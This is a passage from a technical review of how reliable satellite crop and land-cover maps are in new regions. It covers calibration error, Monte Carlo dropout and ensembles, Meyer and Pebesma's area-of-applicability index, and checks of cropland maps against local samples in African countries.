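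Average confidence minus overall accuracy is a simpler measure, and here it is 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04. It is smaller because the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel. If a model is overconfident in every bin, no errors cancel and the two measures are equal.

A low calibration error doesn't make a map useful. If 30% of a region is maize, a model that labels every pixel maize with 30% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The measure also needs labels, so nobody can calculate it in a region without ground truth.

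### A released crop model in 12 countries

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a model as many users would apply it, by downloading it and running it in a new place without further training. The model is a version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a successor to the Prithvi model that Adjei tested on African maize yields. Its developers pretrained it on a global archive of satellite images, then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 samples, all from the United States, to recognise 13 crop and land-cover classes. It takes three images of the same place on different dates, with 30-metre pixels.

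Kolluru and colleagues ran it at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared the results with regional reference maps:

| Region | Sites | Mean accuracy | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy varied widely among sites within a region. In the United States it reached 0.84 at Kearney, Nebraska, and in Europe it was as low as 0.24 at Ravenna, Italy.

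Europe ranks last on accuracy but second on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare crop counts as much as a widespread forest. If forest covers 80% of a scene and four crops cover 5% each, a model that labels everything forest has an accuracy of 0.80. Its F1 is 0.89 for forest and zero for each crop, so its macro-F1 is only 0.18. In a scene with five equally common classes, a model that gets half of each class right, with its errors spread evenly, scores 0.50 on both measures.

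The Canadian scenes resemble the first case, because a few land-cover classes dominate them and the model missed most of the minor crops. The European scenes have a more even mix. Kolluru and colleagues report both measures because someone who wants a forest map would rank the regions differently from someone looking for sorghum fields.

### The same place in the wrong season

A crop model can fail in a new region because the fields differ or because the images come from the wrong part of the local growing season. To separate these causes, Kolluru and colleagues ran the model twice at each of eight sites, once with three images from the local growing season and once with images from outside it. The place, year, reference map and model stayed the same, so crops, soils, field sizes and distance from the training region could not explain any difference between the runs.

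Each cell in the table gives the value in season, then out of season. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty explained below.

| Site | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, US | 0.84, 0.36 | 0.85, 0.76 | 0.004, 0.401 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| Urbana, US | 0.76, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.57 | 0.027, 0.463 | 0.68, 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, US | 0.69, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.030, 0.076 | 1.05, 1.12 |
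| Dimmitt, US | 0.46, 0.23 | 0.57, 0.52 | 0.113, 0.295 | 1.26, 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69, 0.43 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.059, 0.185 | 0.77, 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.187, 0.423 | 1.10, 1.17 |
| Thizy, France | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.032, 0.028 | 1.14, 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64, 0.48 | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.025, 0.129 | 0.90, 1.21 |

At Urbana, Illinois, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.10 out of season, while average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. The out-of-season gap between confidence and accuracy (0.565 − 0.102 before rounding) equals the reported calibration error of 0.463. The gap and the calibration error agree to within 0.001 at all eight sites out of season, so the model was overconfident in practically every confidence bin, including the low-confidence ones.

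The failure least visible in the model's confidence was at Giurgiu, where accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.19 while average confidence stayed at about 0.61. A user looking only at the confidence map would have had no reason to prefer one set of images to the other.

Most of the errors were in the crop classes. Out of season, these kept only 12 to 19% of their F1 score, while land-cover classes such as open water and natural vegetation kept 66 to 93%. A single image can be enough to recognise a lake, but telling crops apart depends on when each one greens and ripens. At Kearney, the model's catch-all class "other" grew from under 1% of the scene to 39%. Almost none of those labels were right, yet their average confidence was 0.77. The smaller, older Prithvi model was less accurate but also less confident when wrong, giving the same class a confidence of 0.46.

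The share of pixels that the model got wrong with at least 50% confidence ranged from 12% at Thizy to 51% at Kearney and Urbana. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the pixels to which it gives 60% confidence. The 12% at Thizy, where the calibration error was only 0.028, is about what a well-calibrated model would produce. The 51% at Kearney is more than a well-calibrated model would produce, because the model's confidence there was 0.40 higher than its accuracy.

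Kolluru and colleagues conclude that poor timing explains much of the accuracy gap between continents, but the pairs show only that it can cause a loss as large as that gap. With images from the right season, the four US sites in the table average 0.69 and the two European sites 0.50. That difference of 0.19 is most of the 0.24 gap between the full sets of US and European sites. Two European sites are too few to be sure, but much of the gap seems to have other causes, such as different crops or errors in the reference maps.

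### Monte Carlo dropout as a warning

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off when they use the model. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the model many times on the same image. Kolluru and colleagues ran the crop model 20 times with a dropout rate of 10%, averaged the probabilities, and calculated the entropy of the average:

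entropy = −sum over classes of (probability × natural logarithm of the probability)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With 13 classes, it reaches its maximum of about 2.6 when they are all equally likely.

Suppose half the runs give a pixel a 90% chance of wheat and 10% of maize, and the other half give the reverse. Each run has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50% for each crop, which has an entropy of 0.69. The difference of 0.37 measures how much the runs disagree, which can't be determined from the confidence of a single run.

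Out of season, entropy rose at all eight sites. Kolluru and colleagues count this as flagging every failure, and they recommend replacing ordinary confidence with Monte Carlo or ensemble estimates wherever the timing might be wrong. But average confidence also fell at all eight sites, so the two measures do equally well if both are judged by whether they moved in the right direction. Kolluru and colleagues applied that test only to entropy and judged confidence by whether it matched the accuracy.

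The size of the rise in entropy was also a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.03 at Thizy, where entropy rose by 0.17, and by 0.24 at Giurgiu, where entropy rose by only 0.06.

A user in a new region usually has one map and needs to know whether its entropy is too high. Kolluru and colleagues did not try an alarm threshold or report a false-alarm rate, but their figures allow a rough test. An alarm set at an entropy of 1.06 would go off for every out-of-season run except Kearney, seven of the eight, and for three in-season runs, at Dimmitt, Giurgiu and Thizy. An alarm set to go off when average confidence drops below 0.64 would flag the same ten runs. The alarms at Dimmitt and Giurgiu are partly justified, since fewer than half of the pixels there were right even in season.

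Lowering the entropy threshold far enough to catch Kearney would flag six of the eight in-season runs. Nobody could have picked these thresholds before seeing the results.

The area under the ROC curve is a common way to compare warning signals without choosing a threshold. *ST-LoRA* (2026) uses it to test an uncertainty method for crop mapping. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kolluru and colleagues' eight in-season and eight out-of-season runs form 64 such pairs. Entropy ranks 50 of them correctly (0.78) and average confidence ranks 48 correctly (0.75). With only eight sites, that difference is negligible.

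The two signals are probably so similar in part because dropout acted only on the model's last layers, the only ones that have it in the released version. The main part of the network, which turns the images into an embedding, gave the same result in all 20 runs. If it turns a badly timed image into an embedding that looks like a familiar crop, every run starts from the same mistake. Individual runs also matched the model's ordinary labels on 98.2 to 99.6% of pixels, so most of the entropy probably came from uncertainty within each run, which the ordinary probabilities already contain. Kolluru and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on the model's uncertainty for the same reason.

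Entropy may be more useful for comparing several maps of one place. At every site, the images from the right season gave lower entropy and higher confidence. A user who doesn't know the local growing season could run the model on several sets of dates and look more closely at those with the lowest entropy. However, each site had only two sets of dates, and the better set can still give a bad map, as it did at Giurgiu.

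### Ensembles and other methods

An ensemble of classifiers can disagree more than 20 dropout runs do, because each member trains separately from a different random starting point. Kolluru and colleagues cite a paper on such ensembles, *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that one model's confidence doesn't reveal unfamiliar input. But the main comparison in *SHRUG-FM* tests which signals from an ensemble, or from the model's inputs and embeddings, best identify images that the model maps badly, and it doesn't include a single model's confidence.

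The tasks were mapping burn scars, floods and landslides. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues counted an image as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. They ranked the images by how much the ensemble members disagreed, and also trained a small decision tree to combine disagreement with other signals, including how unusual the terrain was and how far the image's embedding was from those of the pretraining images. The table shows the share of failures among the images they kept.

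| Task | All images | Half with least disagreement | Half chosen by the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Floods | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Landslides | 53% | 41% | 43% |

Disagreement alone cut the failure rate by more than half for burn scars and by about half for floods. The combined method was clearly better than disagreement alone only for burn scars, and it had no clear advantage on any task when the researchers kept three-quarters of the images instead of half. The landslide test had only 68 images.

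Separating disagreement from ordinary uncertainty helped with burn scars. When the researchers kept the half of the images with the lowest average entropy within ensemble members, 24% of those images failed, compared with 14% when they kept the half with the least disagreement between members. This suggests that Kolluru and colleagues might have had a better warning signal if they had measured disagreement separately, although the gain might have been small because their runs disagreed so little.

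The decision tree learned its thresholds from labelled images of the same task, and the burn-scar images all came from the United States. In a region without labels, a user would have to borrow thresholds from elsewhere without knowing whether they still apply. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newly labelled data.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found less encouraging results with ensembles that need less computing. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 frozen image models: 15 pretrained models, including a smaller version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, and one untrained baseline. They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84, and the models pretrained on satellite images had an average calibration error of 0.03. At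 the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34 and those models' calibration error rose to 0.40. The calibration error of general image models, pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached only 0.24.

They tried three remedies:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, changed the satellite models' calibration error at the third level of cloud from 0.400 to 0.403.
- An ensemble of five classifiers on the same frozen model helped partially. For Prithvi, it lowered the error by 0.026 at the third level, from a starting value of 0.59, but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.
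- A Gaussian process, a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

When the models left the 10% of images with the lowest confidence unlabeled, accuracy on the rest rose if the images were clean. That gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased, because the models assigned high confidence to too many of their mistakes.

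The five classifiers shared one frozen model, so this ensemble has the same weakness as dropout in the last layers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) instead trained ten entire networks separately and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion. At the stronger distortions, these ensembles had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and the other methods tested, but their calibration still got worse as the distortion grew. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

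Training a model of 600 million parameters several times to build an ensemble takes a lot of computation, and someone who downloads a released model has only one copy. ST-LoRA reduces the computation by building its ensemble from a single training run, but the user still has to do that training. Developers rarely do it for them, and none of the 63 accessible models that *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) examines comes with uncertainty estimates.

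A model's uncertainty seems to be better at identifying poorly mapped images than wrong pixels. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maps of crops in France and forest types around the world. Ensembles of five networks made more accurate maps, but were no better at finding the wrong pixels than a single network's highest softmax probability. However, the average uncertainty over a whole image closely tracked the accuracy of that image's map, so a mapping team could use it to decide which scenes to check first. The crop models were trained and tested on French fields, so the result may not hold in another country.

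These studies cover simulated cloud, distorted photographs, disasters and familiar farmland, but none tests whether an ensemble's disagreement flags a crop map that is wrong because the model is being used in a new country. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking at embeddings instead of confidence, for example by measuring how far an image's embedding is from those of the training images.

### Checking the dates and the class list

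A local crop calendar shows when farmers plant and harvest, so a user can avoid the wrong season without a confidence score. An agriculture ministry or extension officer can often provide one. Someone who applied US maize dates to Zambia would miss most of the season.

The spacing of the images also affects accuracy. Kolluru and colleagues tried 818 combinations of image dates at 20 sites. Among combinations within the growing season, average accuracy rose from 0.49 with images 15 days apart to 0.60 at 75 days, and was close to 0.60 for spacings from 45 to 90 days. Images taken close together are nearly identical, so they show little about how the crop develops. Maize and soybean sites did best at 75 days, wheat and mixed-crop sites at 90, and the two cotton and sorghum sites at 60. The need for wide spacing limits early warning, because a map made in the middle of the season cannot use later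 images.

Kolluru and colleagues also merged classes that the model often confused, reducing the number from 13 to 10. They combined forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". Accuracy rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, with gains ranging from 2 points in the United States to 19 in Canada, and macro-F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

Merging two classes cannot lower accuracy, because confusing them no longer counts as an error. Macro-F1 can also rise without any improvement in the map, since merging two badly mapped classes leaves one low score in the average instead of two. The researchers call the merger a gain rather than a trade of detail for accuracy. That is true for users who don't need the distinctions, but a ministry that wants to know how much sorghum farmers planted would lose that information. The researchers chose the mergers using the same 37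 sites on which they measured the gain, so the model might confuse different classes in a new region.

### Limits of the crop study

The researchers needed a reference map to score the model, so all 37 sites have one. Those maps come from well-funded mapping programmes, but they contain errors. The European map is about 80% accurate, according to its makers. If its errors were unrelated to the model's, a model that was right on half of the pixels would agree with the map on only about 41% of them, so the mean European accuracy of 0.40 is probably too low. The errors matter less for the seasonal pairs, because both runs at a site used the same map.

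The scoring also makes the model look better because Kolluru and colleagues left out pixels where the reference map records a crop with no counterpart among the model's 13 classes. The model still labels those fields, so a user would get wrong labels for them.

None of the sites is in Africa or South Asia. A half-hectare plot there covers fewer than six of the model's 30-metre pixels, and many of those would include a neighbour's crop. In the study's cloud tests, the model became unreliable when cloud covered more than a quarter of the scene, and in much of the rain-fed tropics the growing season is the cloudy season. A user there may have to use either cloudy images or clear ones taken outside the growing season, and nobody has measured how the model's confidence changes in either case.

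## Mapping where a model's test results stop applying

A held-out region test gives one score for a whole region, but that score may not hold in every part of it. The model's confidence is only a weak guide to where the score fails. Another way to find those areas is to compare the inputs at each place on the map with those in the training data. Satellite images and climate records cover every pixel, so the comparison needs no ground truth from the target region, but it does require the training data, which the makers of a released map or model may not have published.

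In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) turned this comparison into a procedure for mapping a model's area of applicability. Within this area, the inputs resemble the training data closely enough for the average error to be about what cross-validation found.

### The dissimilarity index

A model's inputs are also called its predictors. The procedure starts from the predictor values of the training samples and of each new location:

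1. Standardise each predictor by subtracting its average over the training samples and dividing by its standard deviation. Millimetres of rain and percentages of clay are then on the same scale.
2. Multiply each standardised predictor by its importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when the developer shuffles that predictor's values at random.
3. Find the distance from each new location to its nearest training sample. To get the distance, square the difference in each predictor, add the squares and take the square root.
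4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training samples.

dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training sample ÷ average distance between training samples

A location with an index of 0 has the same predictor values as a training sample. If the index is above 1, the location is further from its nearest training sample than training samples are from each other on average. These distances measure differences in predictor values, not kilometres. A farm on another continent can have an index near 0, while a mountaintop next to a surveyed valley can have a high one.

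Suppose a model predicts maize yields from rainfall and soil clay content, and was trained on four fields in two villages. Across the four fields, rainfall averages 800 mm with a standard deviation of 200 mm, and clay averages 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The importance of rainfall is 6 and that of clay is 2.5. A field with 600 mm of rain therefore has a weighted rainfall of (600 − 800) ÷ 200 × 6 = −6.

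| Location | Rainfall | Clay | Weighted rainfall | Weighted clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry village, sandy field | 600 mm | 20% | −6 | −2.5 |
| Dry village, clay field | 600 mm | 40% | −6 | 2.5 |
| Wet village, sandy field | 1,000 mm | 20% | 6 | −2.5 |
| Wet village, clay field | 1,000 mm | 40% | 6 | 2.5 |
| New location P | 650 mm | 28% | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| New location Q | 800 mm | 30% | 0 | 0 |

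The two fields in each village are 5 apart. Fields with the same soil in different villages are 12 apart, and the remaining pairs are 13 apart, so the average distance over the six pairs is 10. P is closest to the dry village's sandy field. It differs from that field by 1.5 and 2, which gives a distance of 2.5 and, after dividing by 10, an index of 0.25. Q is 6.5 from all four fields, so its index is 0.65.

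Q has the average rainfall and clay content of the training fields, so it would pass a check that each predictor is within the training range. Its index is higher than P's because no training field has both medium rainfall and medium clay content.

### Setting the threshold

Meyer and Pebesma base the threshold on the distances between training and test samples in cross-validation, where groups of samples, called folds, take turns as test data. They recalculate the index for each training sample, measuring to the nearest sample in a different fold. They then discard outliers, meaning values above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so that a few unusual samples don't enlarge the area. The largest remaining value is the threshold, because cross-validation did not test the model on anything less familiar, apart from the outliers.

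Suppose a random split of the four fields puts one field from each village in each of two folds. Each field's neighbour, 5 away, is then in the other fold, so all four indices and the threshold are 0.5. P is inside the area and Q is outside.

With spatial folds, each village is its own fold. The nearest field in the other fold is now 12 away, which raises the threshold to 1.2, so P and Q both fall inside the area where the test results apply. A location with 1,500 mm of rain and 40% clay has an index of 1.5, so it stays outside with either split.

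Q is no easier to predict than before, but the error that applies within the area has changed. Random folds give a small area and the low error for fields close to surveyed ones, while spatial folds give a large area and the higher error for villages without surveyed fields. A map that combines the large area with the low error is misleading, and readers can spot this only if the developer reports which folds produced each figure.

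Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with 500 simulated samples in 50 tight clusters, where the outcome ranges from 0 to 1. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.019, and the actual error was 0.022 inside the small area where that estimate was meant to apply. With whole clusters held out, the cross-validation error was 0.036, and the actual error was 0.046 inside a much larger area. They call the estimated and actual errors comparable, though in the second case the actual error was 28% higher than the estimate.

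The exact boundary is partly a convention. In an earlier, 2020 version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma used the 95th percentile of the cross-validation indices. They chose it from six candidates because, in their simulations, it made the error inside the area match the cross-validation error. In their main example, the later rule raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.64, so a location with an index of 0.62 went from outside the area to inside it. Free software for the calculation includes the CAST package and *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023).

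### How well the index tracks error

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated data because the test requires knowing the true value everywhere. They made 81 artificial maps of Europe, each calculated from six climate variables, and sampled each map at 25 to 100 random points. They then trained 972 random forests on 19 climate variables, including those six.

The actual error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area but was considerably higher outside. In the paper's most detailed example, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index was highest in the Alps and on Norway's west coast. Its correlation with the size of the error at each location was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

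The usual uncertainty measure for a random forest is how much its trees' predictions differ, but this did not match the pattern of the errors. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree keeps predicting the average of the samples at the edge, so the predictions can be similar but wrong.

The index is a weaker guide to error within the area. Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each location there, and the estimates explained only 21% of the variation in the true error, on average across the simulations. Map users can therefore rely on the boundary more than on small differences in the index inside it.

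One reason is that the index depends only on the nearest sample, so a location close to one isolated field gets the same value as a location close to a hundred. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) count how many training samples lie within the threshold distance. In the maize example with random folds, P has two such samples and Q has none.

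Another test used an artificial map of Europe with 100 samples. When the samples were spread at random, error estimates based on the count accounted for 74% of the variation in the true error, compared with 57% for estimates based on the index. When the samples were clustered, the figures were 71% and 40%. Locations inside the area but with few similar samples had larger errors than cross-validation suggested.

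In the same simulation, with randomly spread samples, 90% of the map was inside the area. The error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area, so the 10% outside it produced more than 80% of the total squared error.

Schumacher and colleagues also mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 survey plots. The index was low in the western Amazon, but few training plots were similar, so a map with only the boundary would not show how little data supports the predictions there. The true richness is unknown, so we can't tell from this example whether those predictions are worse.

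All these simulations favour the method because the outcome is an exact function of climate variables that the model receives, so gaps in the training data are almost the only source of error. Both teams expect a weaker link where the predictors explain the outcome poorly, which was the case for Adjei's maize yields.

### A forest map in the Carpathians

Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, applied the index to a real mapping task. They trained a model to recognise old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains from terrain, distance to roads and embeddings from TESSERA, a foundation model for satellite data. The area of applicability covered 98.4% of the forest in the study area and 65% of the forest across the whole Carpathian range. Across the range, coverage was at least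 78% at elevations between 700 and 2,000 metres but only 18% below 400 metres.

Ratsakatika and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy outside the study area, and they warn that the 65% describes how well the training data cover the inputs, not how accurate the map is. Their model scored 0.84 with spatial folds, on a scale where a model without skill gets 0.21 and a perfect one gets 1. It scored 0.73 when they also removed training parcels within 10 kilometres of the test area. They set the threshold without this buffer, so 0.84 is formally the score for the area within that threshold. But they recommend the buffered test for unseen landscapes, so 0.73 is the safer expectation for forests elsewhere in the Carpathians, even those within the threshold.

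### Distances between embeddings

Ratsakatika and colleagues treated each of the 128 numbers in a TESSERA embedding as an ordinary predictor. The method can also use the embeddings that a deep network calculates internally. Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* on 480,038 satellite images from ten European countries. They measured how far each image's embedding was from those of the nearest training images and rejected images whose distance exceeded a threshold.

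On the three tasks tested, the error on accepted images was about 9% above the reference error. With straight-line distance, the increase over the reference error was 18 to 44 percentage points larger for rejected images, so the boundary separated better predictions from worse ones. But the best way to measure distance depended on the task. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths, widened the gap between accepted and rejected images by 27 points for whole-image classification and narrowed it by 9 points on a regression task. A user without labels in the target region could not tell which distance works better there. All the images come from Europe, so the test provides little evidence about smallholder farms in the tropics.

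Embeddings add another problem because a single number in them can reflect several unrelated land features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) examines AlphaEarth, a Google model that describes each 10-metre pixel with 64 numbers, and compares those numbers with maps of 20 groups of land features, such as water and cropland. The median number was related to 12 of the 20 groups. If one number is high for deciduous forest in the source region and for irrigated cropland elsewhere, a cropland pixel can lie close to the forest samples. The index is then low, and the model maps the crops as forest.

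Benson and colleagues tried to separate the mixed meanings with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of 1,024 numbers, of which only about 16 are active for a typical pixel. They measured the distances between these lists but concluded that the method is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues are more sceptical about embedding distances in general. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), they found, using simulated and real radar images, that detecting unfamiliar inputs in a network's embeddings could not replace measuring its accuracy. For now, the review *Earth Embeddings* (2026) recommends starting with simple models on top of embeddings and inspecting their failures by region and class.

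### What the index cannot detect

The index measures only how much a place's inputs differ from the training data. A place with familiar inputs falls inside the area even if those inputs relate to outcomes differently there. For example, the index is near 0 for a Zambian maize field that a model trained on French greenness values misclassifies as wheat. Meyer and Pebesma therefore call being inside the area a precondition for a reliable prediction, not a guarantee.

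A change in how common a class is can also go undetected. In the Romanian study, 21% of the labelled parcels were old-growth, and 74% of the parcels the model mapped as old-growth were correctly classified. Old-growth and primary forests make up less than 3% of Europe's forests. If 3% of parcels were old-growth and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the parcels it mapped as old-growth would be correctly classified, even if every parcel had an index near 0.

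The index reflects only differences in the predictors the model uses. In the maize example, a location with 600 mm of rain and 70% clay has an index of 0.75, above the threshold from random folds. If the developer had left clay out of the model, the index would be 0, because the dry village has the same rainfall. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that a model without an important predictor may be extrapolating to a new region even though all its available inputs resemble the training data. Leaving out a predictor can therefore enlarge the area without improving the map.

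Adding predictors doesn't necessarily solve this, because the weights come from the source region. Suppose the developer of the French crop model adds soil salinity. If few French fields are salty, salinity hardly improves the predictions, and its weight will be small. If the weight is zero, a very salty field in the target region can have the same index as an ordinary one. Meyer and Pebesma note that different ways of estimating importance give different areas. Transforming a predictor can also change the area. A random forest makes the same predictions from rainfall in millimetres as from its logarithm, but the distances used to calculate the index change.

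The index can also exclude places where the model works, because a high index means only that nobody has tested the model under such conditions. If maize responds to 1,500 mm of rain much as it does to 1,000 mm, a model tested at 1,000 mm could also predict well at 1,500 mm.

### What to show outside the area

Meyer and Pebesma advise showing predictions only inside the area of applicability and masking the rest of the map. A mask stops people from relying on untested predictions, but people outside the area may then be left out of decisions based on the map. Suppose a district has 50,000 hectares of farmland, 20,000 of them outside the area, and the map shows 12,000 hectares of maize in the remaining 30,000. If maize covers the same share of the masked land, there are another 8,000 hectares there. A ministry whose software counts blank pixels as zero would report 12,000 hectares instead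 of 20,000, and fertiliser allocated by maize area would fall 40% short.

The same can happen in conservation. If the Romanian model's map masked most of the Carpathian forest below 400 metres, officials using the map to choose forests for protection would not consider the masked forest. Surveyors often rarely visit the places where a model's test results don't apply, so masking those places can add to a disadvantage they already have.

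A warning, such as hatching over the uncertain area, keeps the prediction visible, so an extension officer who knows the district can compare it with what farmers there grow. But the hatching is lost when someone adds up the pixels in a spreadsheet or feeds the map into another model. The errors can also be much larger than a reader would guess from a warning. In Meyer and Pebesma's detailed example, they were about six times as large outside the area where the model's test results apply as inside it.

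Readers could judge the size of the error from a wider interval, but the developer needs evidence to set its width. Meyer and Pebesma repeat cross-validation with folds that differ more and more from each other, then fit a curve relating the error to the index. In their clustered example, this raised the highest index with an error estimate from 0.50 to 0.79. Above that, no pair of training samples was different enough to test the model, so any interval would be a guess.

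Wide intervals can also harm the people they describe. If a crop insurer pays only when yields are clearly below one tonne per hectare, a farmer whose interval runs from 0.3 to 3 tonnes may never receive a payment, even after a failed harvest.

A mask is better when software will use the map without a person looking at it, as long as the software treats blanks as missing data. When a local official will read the map, a warning that explains why is more useful. In both cases, the developer should state how much farmland and how many people are outside the area where the test results apply, and give the best alternative figure, such as the official district average.

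The excluded places also show where new field data would help most. Ratsakatika and colleagues identified 320,000 hectares of Carpathian forest that lay outside the area where the test results apply and most closely matched old-growth forest in the training data, and recommend collecting labels there. A planner can add a candidate site to the training samples and recalculate the area before anyone visits, because the index depends on the site's predictor values, not on what surveyors find there.

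## Checking a satellite map with a small local sample

Comparing a region's inputs with the training data shows where a model's test results may not apply, but measuring its map's accuracy there requires ground truth from the region. A few hundred points are often enough if a computer picks them at random and the analyst weights the results correctly. Published accuracy figures can't replace this check because they average over countries, and the same map may be good in one and nearly useless in another.

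### Eleven cropland maps in eight countries

Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, tested 11 public cropland maps on 3,386 random points in eight countries. At least two people labelled each point from high-resolution satellite images, without knowing what the maps showed there.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of mapped cropland that really is cropland, and recall, the share of real cropland that the map shows. The table shows the average F1 across the maps, the best single map, and the scores of a widely used map from the software company Esri.

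| Country | Points | Cropland points | Average F1 | Best single map | Esri's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Malawi | 154 | 31 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Togo | 182 | 51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Zambia | 489 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kenya | 573 | 36 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
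| Mali | 447 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Esri's map was the best of the 11 in Zambia, but in Togo it detected only 12% of the cropland. In Mali it labelled every point as non-cropland, which gave it an F1 of zero but an accuracy of 0.97, because only about 2% of the points were cropland. The Mali sample had ten cropland points, which is too few to rank the other maps there.

The direction of the errors also differed between countries. In Tanzania, the maps had an average precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.51, so they missed about half the cropland. In Uganda, precision was 0.38 and recall 0.66, so most of the land they marked as cropland was something else. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of mapped to true cropland area, so a map with these average scores would show about 60% of the true area in Tanzania and 1.7 times the true area in Uganda.

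In every country, all the maps agreed on cropland in fewer than 0.5% of pixels. Combining them by majority vote gave a good map but not the best one, partly because some maps share inputs and make the same mistakes. F1 was only weakly related to pixel size.

In newer and larger comparisons, the most accurate map also varies by region. In *Comparison and Independent Validation of Global High-resolution Remote Sensing Cropland Extent Products*, Hao, Chen and colleagues checked seven maps against more than 30,000 points worldwide. The European Space Agency's WorldCereal was the most accurate overall, at 87%, but Esri's map was the most accurate in Africa, at 83%.

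That is surprising, since Esri's map had one of the lowest average F1 scores in the eight African countries. The two studies used different points and years, but the choice of measure probably matters too. Where cropland is scarce, a map that shows very little of it can still have high overall accuracy. A ministry in Togo that relied on the continental ranking could choose a map that misses most of the country's fields.

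### The same gap in WILDS

Researchers measured regional gaps in the accuracy of satellite models before most of these maps existed. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes one in which a model must recognise 62 kinds of building or land use in satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Standard models classified 32.3% of the images correctly in the region where they did worst. Models whose training data included images like the test images classified 48.6% correctly there, so most of the loss came from the shift rather than from harder images.

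Models generally perform worst in Africa, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports that Africa supplies only 2% of the training images but 12% of the test images. This shortage doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The difference between regions appeared only when the models were also tested on later years, so a model that does equally well everywhere today may not do so in later years.

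WILDS also tests wealth prediction in African countries left out of training. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth fell from 0.60 to 0.45, measured in either urban or rural areas, whichever the model handled worse. Three training methods meant to make models more robust did not beat ordinary training on either satellite benchmark. More recent methods have raised accuracy on the land-use images without removing the gap. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports 50.2% over all regions, still 8.9 points below the same model's accuracy on familiar images.

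### Why wealth and yield maps shrink toward the mean

Maps of a quantity, such as wealth or crop yield, also tend to overstate low values and understate high ones. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average outcome of all the places that look alike to it. If two villages look the same from space, but one scores 10 on a wealth index and the other scores 30, the model predicts 20 for both.

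The size of this effect follows from the model's R². If a prediction is the true average for places with those inputs, its errors are unrelated to the prediction itself. The covariance between prediction and truth then equals the variance of the predictions, which gives:

slope of prediction against truth = variance of predictions ÷ variance of truth = R²

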